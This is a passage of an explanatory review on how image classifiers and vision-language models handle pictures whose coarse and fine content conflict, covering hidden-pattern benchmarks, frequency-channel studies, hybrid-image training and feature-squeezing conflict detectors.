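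Image generators can now produce ordinary-looking scenes whose coarse and fine content conflict. An add-on called ControlNet makes the generator follow a given pattern, so the large light and dark areas of a street or a lake can form a word or the outline of an animal. People find the hidden content by squinting or stepping back.

Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, made 112 such pictures, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. They tested eleven models, the newest of which included o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they asked what was in the picture and whether it contained anything hidden, no model found the hidden content more than 5.4 per cent of the time, and most never found it. Telling the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast did not help, nor did showing them worked examples. When the team shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels,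 accuracy rose to between 91 and 100 per cent.

*ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 84 of the pictures with a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At full size, the model found 3.6 per cent of both the hidden objects and the hidden words. Shrinking the pictures helped much less than in the original study. At the best size, the model found 30 per cent of the objects and 57 per cent of the words.

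Scoring may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues judged answers by hand and accepted a general category such as "face", while Liu and colleagues used an automatic match that often required a specific name. The original procedure also included a follow-up question that contained the correct answer, so a model could succeed by agreeing. It is unclear from the paper whether the team used this question on the shrunken pictures.

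Liu and colleagues also built a larger test, FreqBlind, with 6,000 pictures that hide 50 outlines and 50 four-letter strings in different scenes. Half of the strings are real words. The hidden pattern comes in three strengths. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that something is hidden and ask it to name the hidden pattern.

They compared several ways of presenting the pictures. One comes from *SMSP* (2026), which found that even the most advanced models it tested lost over 65 per cent of their accuracy when characters were hidden in a scene, and attributed the loss to strong high-frequency detail in the background. Its remedy is to add views with the fine detail removed. ControlTrace, the team's own method, is a small network trained to reconstruct the hidden pattern as a plain grey picture, which the vision-language model then reads. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

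| What the model receives | Outlines: weak | Outlines: medium | Outlines: strong | Words: weak | Words: medium | Words: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size picture | 1.1% | 5.5% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| Picture shrunk to 40 pixels | 2.8% | 18.1% | 37.4% | 9.1% | 68.8% | 82.9% |
| Original and three low-frequency views | 12.7% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 17.6% | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Reconstructed pattern | 45.4% | 65.6% | 69.6% | 28.3% | 75.1% | 81.5% |

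In a sample of the original patterns, shown without any scene, the model named 78 per cent of the outlines and 80 per cent of the words, so some errors in the bottom row are failures to name a clear picture.

### What recovery after shrinking implies

The model can identify the hidden content from the coarse layout once shrinking the image removes the fine detail, so its failure at full size is not due to missing information or to an unfamiliar word or object.

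Besides changing the frequencies, shrinking an image makes each patch cover more of the scene. In an efficiency test by Liu and colleagues, it reduced the model's input from 384 tokens to 85. Blurring avoids this problem because it keeps the image the same size. Across all three strengths, a Gaussian blur of 8 pixels raised accuracy on outlines from 6 to 35 per cent, more than shrinking to 40 pixels did, so removing detail is enough to improve accuracy.

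The amount of blur matters, especially for the weakest outlines. Using the formula from the section on hybrid images, the blur widths correspond to these cutoffs:

| Blur width | Approximate cutoff, cycles per image | Accuracy on weak outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 24 | 2.3% |
| 8 pixels | 12 | 11.0% |
| 16 pixels | 6 | 15.0% |
| 24 pixels | 4 | 5.3% |
| 32 pixels | 3 | 2.1% |

A light blur leaves too much of the scene, and a heavy one destroys the outline as well, so choosing the right blur requires knowing the size of the hidden content. Asking the model about several views doesn't fully solve this. Liu and colleagues also tested a method in which the model answered separately for seven altered views of each picture. At least one answer was right for 45 per cent of the outlines, but the most common answer was right for only 19 per cent.

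Some of the recovered readings are partly guesses, since a language model that recognizes three letters of a familiar word can often supply the fourth. When the team replaced real words with anagrams, accuracy on shrunken pictures fell by 34.8 points, though the new letter order may account for some of the fall.

These tests do not show whether the encoder failed to represent the hidden picture at full size or the language model failed to use it, because shrinking and blurring change the encoder's input. Li and colleagues blame the failure on redundancy in the encoder's output. They counted about 1,000 near-identical vectors for large pictures and about 10 for shrunken ones. But an encoder that cuts pictures into 14-pixel squares produces over 5,000 vectors for a picture 1,024 pixels wide and only about 80 for one 128 pixels wide, so the count would fall even if the proportion of repeated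 vectors stayed the same.

ControlTrace shows that a network can extract the hidden pattern without an experimenter choosing a blur, at least when it has trained on thousands of examples of the same hiding method. With a different ControlNet pattern, the network's accuracy on outlines was 4.8 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent for the low-frequency views.

### Missing the hidden picture and denying it

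A model can describe the street without mentioning the hidden word, or it can wrongly answer "no" when asked whether the word is there. The second error is worse for a user, who may think the model has checked.

The follow-up question in *SemVink* nearly separates the two. When a model failed to find the hidden content in a full-size picture, Li and colleagues asked whether the specific word or object was in it. The model only had to agree to succeed, yet o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, and no model succeeded on more than 10.7 per cent of either kind of picture. Most of these failures were presumably denials, though the results do not distinguish an explicit "no" from an evasive reply.

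Liu and colleagues measured denial more directly by allowing the answer "none". They used 1,000 pictures with the weakest hidden outlines, and compared them with pictures of the same scenes generated without a hidden pattern, and with ordinary photographs:

| What Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives | Correct name, hidden outline | Any name, hidden outline | Any name, same scenes without one | Any name, ordinary photographs |
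|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture shrunk to 40 pixels | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| Reconstructed pattern | 36.3% | 61.5% | 3.8% | 5.3% |

With the shrunken pictures, the model answered "none" 96.5 per cent of the time, although they contained a hidden outline. It reported hidden content three times as often in ordinary photographs, which had none, so a "none" answer was almost useless as evidence that a picture had no hidden content. With the reconstructed pattern, the model was much better at detecting hidden content, but it still named the wrong object in about a quarter of the pictures.

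Whether these denials contradict what people see is less certain. The weakest patterns in FreqBlind have a ControlNet strength of 1.0, and Li and colleagues found that people could not perceive hidden content below 1.2. Liu and colleagues did not check whether people could see the outlines, and they did not offer the "none" option for the stronger patterns. Neither team measured the probability behind the answers, so the wording is the only evidence that a flat "none" is confident.

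### Two texts in the same place

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested what people could read. They made 300 pictures with a typeface that draws one text in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft shading at the same letter positions. In their example, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people each saw a fifth of the pictures. At 512 × 512 pixels, they read both texts completely in 96 per cent of the pictures.

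The team tested six recent models from three companies. One prompt simply asked for all the text in the image. The other explained that there were two layers, described how each looked, and told the model to read the shading as if the sharp lines had gone. No model read the shaded text exactly in more than 1 per cent of the full-size pictures with either prompt. When the team shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, neither people nor models could read the outlined text, but both could read the shading. These are the results with the detailed prompt:

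| Model | Outlined text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 64 pixels | Texts returned per picture, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7% | 97.3% | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3% | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0% | 100.0% | 1.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 98.7% | 1.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 98.7% | 1.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0% | 98.3% | 1.03 |

The models failed in different ways. The two Claude models nearly always missed one of the two texts and returned only the other, which the prompt allowed if they could read only one. The Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Luna usually returned a second text, but it was almost always wrong. Sometimes it combined a few correct letters from the shading with plausible letters in the gaps, but mostly it was unrelated to the shaded text. The prompt had included an instruction not to guess. A user would find an invented text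 harder to detect than a missing one because the answer appears complete.

Unlike in the forced choice between a cat and an elephant, the models could report both readings here, and the prompt told them where to look. Newer models and better instructions did not solve the problem. İncidelen and colleagues did not record confidence, so their results do not show whether the invented texts had lower probabilities than the correct ones.

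People had some advantages. They had no time limit and could move closer or farther away, so they may have read one layer after the other. They also saw the pictures at both sizes. The study does not report whether the same person could see the small version first, which would have revealed the shaded text.

The team did not show the models each layer alone at full size either, so the sharp outlines may suppress the shading, or the models may be poor at reading large, soft letters even without the outlines. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to consider the second explanation. It measured how well models detect patterns at different spatial frequencies and found that they did worse than people mainly at low frequencies. Showing the models only the shaded text at full size would test this. If they could read it, the outlines would have to be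 causing the failure.

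## Training to change the weighting, and methods to flag the conflict

Researchers have tried many ways to make networks rely less on fine detail. In the two-cue classifier, these methods move weight from the fine cue to the coarse one. That can change the answer to a hybrid from "tiger" to "cheetah", but if the confidence is still 98 per cent, the user gets no more warning than before. To flag a conflict, a method must make the output for a conflicting picture recognisably different from the output for an ordinary one, for example through lower confidence or a separate warning.

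### Which frequencies noise disrupts

Removing a frequency band makes a picture look unlike any training photograph. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian and colleagues instead covered each band with noise, a method from hearing research called critical band masking. They converted ImageNet photographs to grey, cut the contrast to a fifth, and added noise within a single octave, a range whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. They used seven octaves and four strengths of noise.

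Fourteen people and 76 trained networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For each octave, the team measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50 per cent. If a little noise is enough, recognition depends heavily on that octave. A curve fitted to these thresholds describes each person's or network's "channel", the range of frequencies where noise impairs recognition.

The human channel was one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so noise above and below the human range, which people could ignore, still disrupted them.

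Three properties of the channel (its width, its centre and its peak sensitivity to noise) together accounted for 51 per cent of the variance in shape bias across the networks. Width alone accounted for 29 per cent, and networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Among adversarially trained networks, the three properties accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in accuracy under attack.

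The second figure is weaker than it looks. The ten adversarially trained networks were all ResNet-50s, differing only in the strength of that training, and three unrelated random measurements would account for about a third of the variance among ten networks by chance. The more robust networks also had wider channels, further from the human one, which is the opposite of what Subramanian and colleagues hoped to find. They still suggest that narrower channels might make networks more robust, and they call for experiments to test whether the link is causal.

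Channel width cannot fully explain shape bias either. Adversarial training widens the channel, but in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, strong adversarial training accompanied a rise in ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 74 per cent. Noise also differs from conflicting evidence because it supports no particular rival class, so two networks with the same channel could still classify a hybrid image differently, one by its low frequencies and the other by its high frequencies.

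### A causal test

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shift in frequency use makes networks more robust. They started with networks that had also been trained to make their internal responses more like human brain scans. These networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones, especially when the scans came from later stages of the visual system.

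The team estimated which frequencies each network relied on by computing attacks on it and measuring how their energy was spread across the spectrum. Attacks on the more robust networks had more energy in the human channel (rank correlation of 0.98) and in frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (correlation of 0.87). Reliance on either band could therefore have caused the robustness.

The team then trained new ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and altered 30 or 50 per cent of the training photographs. In each one, they left one band intact and moved the stripes of every Fourier pattern outside it to random positions. This phase scrambling keeps the usual amount of detail at each frequency but destroys what the detail depicts.

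Training on photographs altered to leave only the human channel intact made the networks less robust, and altering more of the photographs reduced robustness further. The attacks confirmed that these networks relied more on the human channel. Training on photographs that kept the low frequencies intact made the networks as robust as ordinary training did, or slightly more so. Training on both kinds of altered photograph again reduced robustness.

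The networks trained towards low frequencies had shifted much further than the brain-guided ones but gained much less resistance to attacks. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency use is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations rather than the main reason the brain-guided networks resist attacks. They acknowledge that changing the training images may not reproduce how frequency preferences work in the brain, where individual neurons differ in their tuning.

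Shao and colleagues' result conflicts more with the earlier suggestion about narrow channels than with the earlier data. They describe the masking study as linking robustness to reliance on the human channel, but the robust networks in that study had the widest channels.

Phase scrambling also removes a cue without adding a conflicting one. Like the blurred photographs in the two-cue illustration, it can shift weight between the cues and so change a network's answer to a hybrid, but the training doesn't reward the network for flagging the conflict.

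### What adversarial training does to frequency use

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the perturbations that fool a network shift towards low frequencies. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) similarly found that the layers of ResNet-18 carried fewer high-frequency components after adversarial training.

A channel can widen by extending towards low frequencies, so this does not necessarily contradict the wider channel. A test in *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) fits that explanation. Noise near the finest frequencies lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-34 by 29.6 percentage points, but that of an adversarially trained one by only 1.5 points. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 66.0 per cent against 73.9. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes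 the same trade-off, in which adversarial training can raise shape bias but tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Bu and colleagues built the preference for low frequencies into the network itself. At several points in the network, their module splits the signal x into a blurred part x̂ and the remaining detail, and recombines them:

$$\text{output}=\alpha\,\hat{x}+(1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x}),\qquad 0.5\le\alpha\le 1$$

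The network computes α from the signal, but α cannot fall below 0.5, so the module can never favour fine detail. On CIFAR-10, the module raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 47.4 to 49.3 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 85.1 to 82.9 per cent. With a larger network and a stronger training method, accuracy rose from 53.9 to 55.2 per cent under attack and fell from 85.6 to 85.2 per cent on ordinary pictures. The module operates on the network's internal signals, so its "low frequencies" are not exactly those of the picture.

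### Training on hybrids with one label

Some researchers have put conflicting pictures into the training set. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, first describe a simpler method, HybridAugment. For each training image xᵢ, it picks another image xⱼ at random, usually from a different class, and makes a hybrid:

$$x_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{LP}(x_i)+\mathrm{HP}(x_j),\qquad \text{label}=y_i$$

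The hybrid keeps the label of the image that supplies the low frequencies. When the team tried the other label, performance fell severely.

The choice of blur may explain much of that fall. The blur covered 3 × 3 pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5, which weights three neighbouring pixels in a row by about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. Even vertical stripes one pixel wide keep 57 per cent of their strength after this blur. The labelled image therefore supplies the larger share of every vertical or horizontal stripe pattern, and the other image dominates only in the finest diagonal detail. These hybrids contain much less conflict than the tiger and cheetah example.

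A second version of the method combines two differently altered copies of the same image, so there is no conflict between classes. The table shows averages over five networks:

| Training pictures | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3% | 54.7% | 94.2% |
| Hybrids of two images from the same class | 20.3% | 48.9% | 93.0% |
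| Hybrids of two images from any classes | 18.3% | 44.0% | 92.9% |
| Hybrids of two altered copies of one image | 14.1% | 38.7% | 94.9% |
| HybridAugment++, both versions together | 8.9% | 31.5% | 95.1% |

The second and third rows differ by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, which is a rough estimate of what conflict between classes adds. The hybrids without that conflict helped more, although part of their gain probably comes from rotations, contrast changes and other alterations to the copies.

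HybridAugment++ adds a step from *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues), which separates the size of each Fourier coefficient (its amplitude) from its angle (its phase). The method combines the phases of one training image with the amplitudes of another and keeps the label of the image that supplied the phases.

Each mixed image keeps the label of the image that supplied its phase, because people recognise objects mostly from phase. In one example, people still saw a revolver after its amplitudes had been replaced by those of a jigsaw puzzle, but a network answered "jigsaw puzzle". Every frequency has both an amplitude and a phase, so separating the two is different from separating coarse detail from fine. HybridAugment++ combines the phases of one image's low-frequency component with the amplitudes of a second image and the high-frequency component of a third, and uses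 the first image's label.

On ImageNet, researchers measure errors on corrupted photographs relative to AlexNet, whose score is set at 100. Chen and colleagues report that their method lowered ResNet-50's score from 80.6 to 65.0. Yucel and colleagues report 67.3 for HybridAugment++ but list Chen's method at 68.9, so which method has the lower error depends on which figure for Chen's method is right.

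### Why one label teaches a fixed winner

Suppose the two-cue classifier starts with a coarse weight of 3 and a fine weight of 7, so it follows the fine cue when the two conflict. Adding hybrids to the training set, each labelled by its coarse half, moves weight to the coarse cue, because that cue by itself classifies every training picture correctly, while the fine cue is wrong on each conflicting one. If the weights reach 9 and 1, the classifier gives the coarse cue's class on a conflicting picture with 99.97 per cent confidence.

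The network has switched from one confident answer to another, and the loss function encourages this by penalising uncertainty even when the evidence in an image conflicts. When the coarse class is the only correct label, an even split between the two classes gives a loss of 0.69, while 99.97 per cent confidence in the coarse class gives a loss of 0.0003.

Training a network to always favor the same frequency band can still be useful. If most disturbances will be noise or attacks in the fine detail, the network should mostly ignore that detail. But it will then be confidently wrong whenever the fine detail is right and the coarse layout is misleading.

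Chen and colleagues tested whether a network trained on CIFAR-10 was more confident on CIFAR-10 pictures than on unfamiliar ones, such as house numbers. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of familiar-unfamiliar pairs in which the familiar picture gets the higher confidence. It rose from 88.1 to 94.7 per cent on average. They describe this as better calibration, but calibration is a different property. HybridAugment++ reached 94.2 per cent on the same test, while the simple hybrids of two images reached only 89.0.

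Such a ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. For example, replacing every confidence p with 0.9 + p/10 would leave the order of the pictures, and therefore the measure, unchanged. But every confidence would be above 0.9, even on pictures where the network had been close to guessing. The test also used pictures from other datasets rather than pictures whose two halves came from different familiar classes.

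### Weight decay and event cameras

Ordinary training settings can also affect how much a network uses fine detail. *Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) studied weight decay, which penalises large weights, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The high-frequency energy in the first layer's filters grew to 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay and to 2.4 times with it.

Lu interprets weight decay as a filter that selectively suppresses high frequencies. But the measurement covers only high-frequency energy, and shrinking every weight by about a third would produce the same reduction. ResNet-18 rescales its signals after the first layer, so uniform shrinkage would hardly affect its answers.

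Lu's tests on altered pictures are better evidence that weight decay changes what the network uses. Weight decay raised accuracy by more than 6 points on low-resolution pictures, compared with 2.4 points on ordinary ones. It also made the network less robust to random noise, which disturbs all frequencies. Lu did not test pictures with conflicting cues.

Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, partly to predict the labels and partly to match a teacher network's probabilities for the same scenes. The teacher had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so picks up edges more reliably than surfaces. The ResNet-34's shape bias on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues rose from 21.2 to 37.5 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent.

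The new network still followed texture in 62.5 per cent of the answers that matched either cue. The team calls the change a shift in preference and, citing Burgert and colleagues, does not claim that it proves the network relies less on texture.

Each time the frequency doubles, power falls by a factor of about 5.5 in ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 2.8 in the event-camera pictures, so the event-camera pictures contain relatively more fine detail, much of it in edges. The preference therefore did not come from a teacher that saw mainly low frequencies. The trained network became more resistant to JPEG compression, which removes fine texture, but less resistant to heavy pixelation, which breaks up outlines.

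A teacher model's probabilities could in principle convey uncertainty as well as answers. But this teacher received each scene with its own shape and surface, so its images contained no cue conflicts that could have lowered its confidence.

### Labels that keep both answers

A training label does not have to name a single winner. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) describes a method that trains on cue-conflict images and divides the label between the shape's class and the texture's class:

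$$\tilde{y}=\gamma\,y_{\text{shape}}+(1-\gamma)\,y_{\text{texture}}$$

The network becomes biased towards shape when γ = 1, where the label names only the shape, and towards texture when γ = 0. An intermediate value gave the best results on a range of recognition tests. *Err on the Side of Texture* also reports that the method improved accuracy on corrupted photographs and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

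A divided label gives a share γ to the shape's class and the rest to the texture's class, so the loss on a conflicting picture is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match those shares. Suppose a classifier has one weight for shape and one for texture. With γ = 0.5, the best weights for a conflicting picture are equal, and each class gets a probability of 0.5. Ordinary photographs still push the sum of the weights up, so the classifier stays confident when the cues agree. With γ = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the logits differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the weights add up to 10, they settle at 5.7 and 4.3, and the classifier gives the shape's class a probability of 0.8.

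This is the only training method described here that directly teaches a network to respond to a conflict with lower confidence, but the training may not carry over to other conflicts. Pictures made by style transfer look unnatural, so a network could learn to split its confidence between classes whenever it detects that look. It might then still give a single confident answer to a frequency hybrid, which looks different. Better accuracy on corrupted photographs does not show whether the network lowers its confidence on other kinds of conflict.

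Soft labels can also make confidence less useful for telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, mix-up, which also blends labels and inspired the method, raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 93.0 to 96.1 per cent but lowered the score on this task from 88.1 to 77.8.

Chen and colleagues also tried keeping both labels of their recombined images. They gave ResNet-18 two output layers, one predicting the class of the image that supplied the phases and the other the class of the image that supplied the amplitudes. A parameter λ set how much the phase output counted, both in training and in the final answer. Performance improved as λ increased, which the team takes as support for relying on phase.

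They blended the two outputs into a single answer, but comparing them could have flagged conflicts. The outputs should give the same class for an ordinary photograph but different classes for a revolver with a jigsaw puzzle's amplitudes. Increasing λ makes this comparison less useful, because at λ = 1 the amplitude output receives no training.

### Comparing a picture with its filtered copy

A warning system can also leave the network as it is and ask it twice. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare a network's answer to a picture with its answer to a simplified, or "squeezed", copy. They simplify the picture by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing, which removes fine detail. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the score, where q is the list of class probabilities:

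$$\text{score}=\sum_{k}\bigl|q_k(x)-q_k(\text{squeeze}(x))\bigr|$$

The score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when they do not overlap. The system flags a picture if the score exceeds a threshold. The method was designed for adversarial perturbations, but it applies equally to a hybrid image whose fine-detail half disappears when blurred.

Suppose a network with ten classes is 95 per cent confident that a picture shows a tiger. The table gives two possible answers to the blurred copy:

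| Class | Original | Blurred copy, coarse cheetah | Blurred copy, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cheetah | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Each of the eight other classes | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Score against the original | – | 1.70 | 1.70 |

In the first case, the network is 95 per cent confident in "tiger" for one version of the image and 90 per cent confident in "cheetah" for the other, which suggests a conflict. In the second, the blur has removed everything useful. The distance between the two predictions is 1.70 in both cases. Averaging the probabilities for the original and the copy also gives "tiger" 0.525 in both, but the average for the runner-up, "cheetah", is 0.475 in the first case and only 0.075 in the second. A conflict detector should therefore require two different, confident answers rather than rely on the distance alone.

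Comparing copies of an image can reveal evidence that a dissonance score would miss, because blurring removes the fine half before that half can suppress the coarse one inside the network, as seemed to happen in the VGG19 hybrids. But VGG19 misclassified most of the coarse halves even when they were shown alone, so many warnings would include a class that is not in the picture.

### False alarms on ordinary photographs

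Feature squeezing relies on the assumption that simplifying an ordinary picture hardly changes the network's answer. A light blur may satisfy that assumption, but it leaves much of a hybrid image's high-frequency content in place. A blur strong enough to expose the low-frequency content also changes the network's answers for many ordinary photographs.

The filtering results of Zhang, Luo and colleagues give a minimum for how many. Their standard network classified 73.2 per cent of whole ImageNet photographs correctly but only 29.3 per cent of copies limited to 25 cycles. Its answer must therefore have changed on at least 44 per cent of the photographs. The table repeats the calculation for three cutoffs, and for a system that gives the blurred copy to a second network trained on blurred pictures:

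| Frequencies kept in the copy | Answers that must differ, same network | Answers that must differ, second network trained on blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 65 | at least 10% | at least 1% |
| 0 to 25 | at least 44% | at least 7% |
| 0 to 10 | at least 69% | at least 21% |

The true shares are probably higher, because the calculation counts only the net loss of correct answers. A few of these photographs may also contain a real conflict. Requiring high confidence in both answers would remove some of the false alarms, but accuracy figures do not show how many.

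Published detection rates can also make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) cites an accuracy of 99.74 per cent for the original detector, on a test set in which half the pictures were attacked. If the detector had the same 0.26 per cent error rate on attacked and ordinary pictures, and one picture in a thousand were attacked, it would correctly flag about 997 pictures in a million and wrongly flag about 2,600. About 72 per cent of its warnings would then be false.

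That accuracy also applies only to attackers who ignore the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* found that feature squeezing did not defend effectively against attackers who took it into account. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, likewise praises feature squeezing only against attacks that do not adapt, and notes that different attacks need different kinds of simplification. Natural conflicts do not adapt to a detector, so this failure matters less for them than the false alarms do.

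A second network trained on blurred pictures reduces the minimum number of false alarms, but it also introduces new disagreements, because even two networks trained separately on the same whole photographs give different answers to some of them. Counting those cases would show how many warnings come from using two networks and how many come from the difference between coarse and fine evidence.
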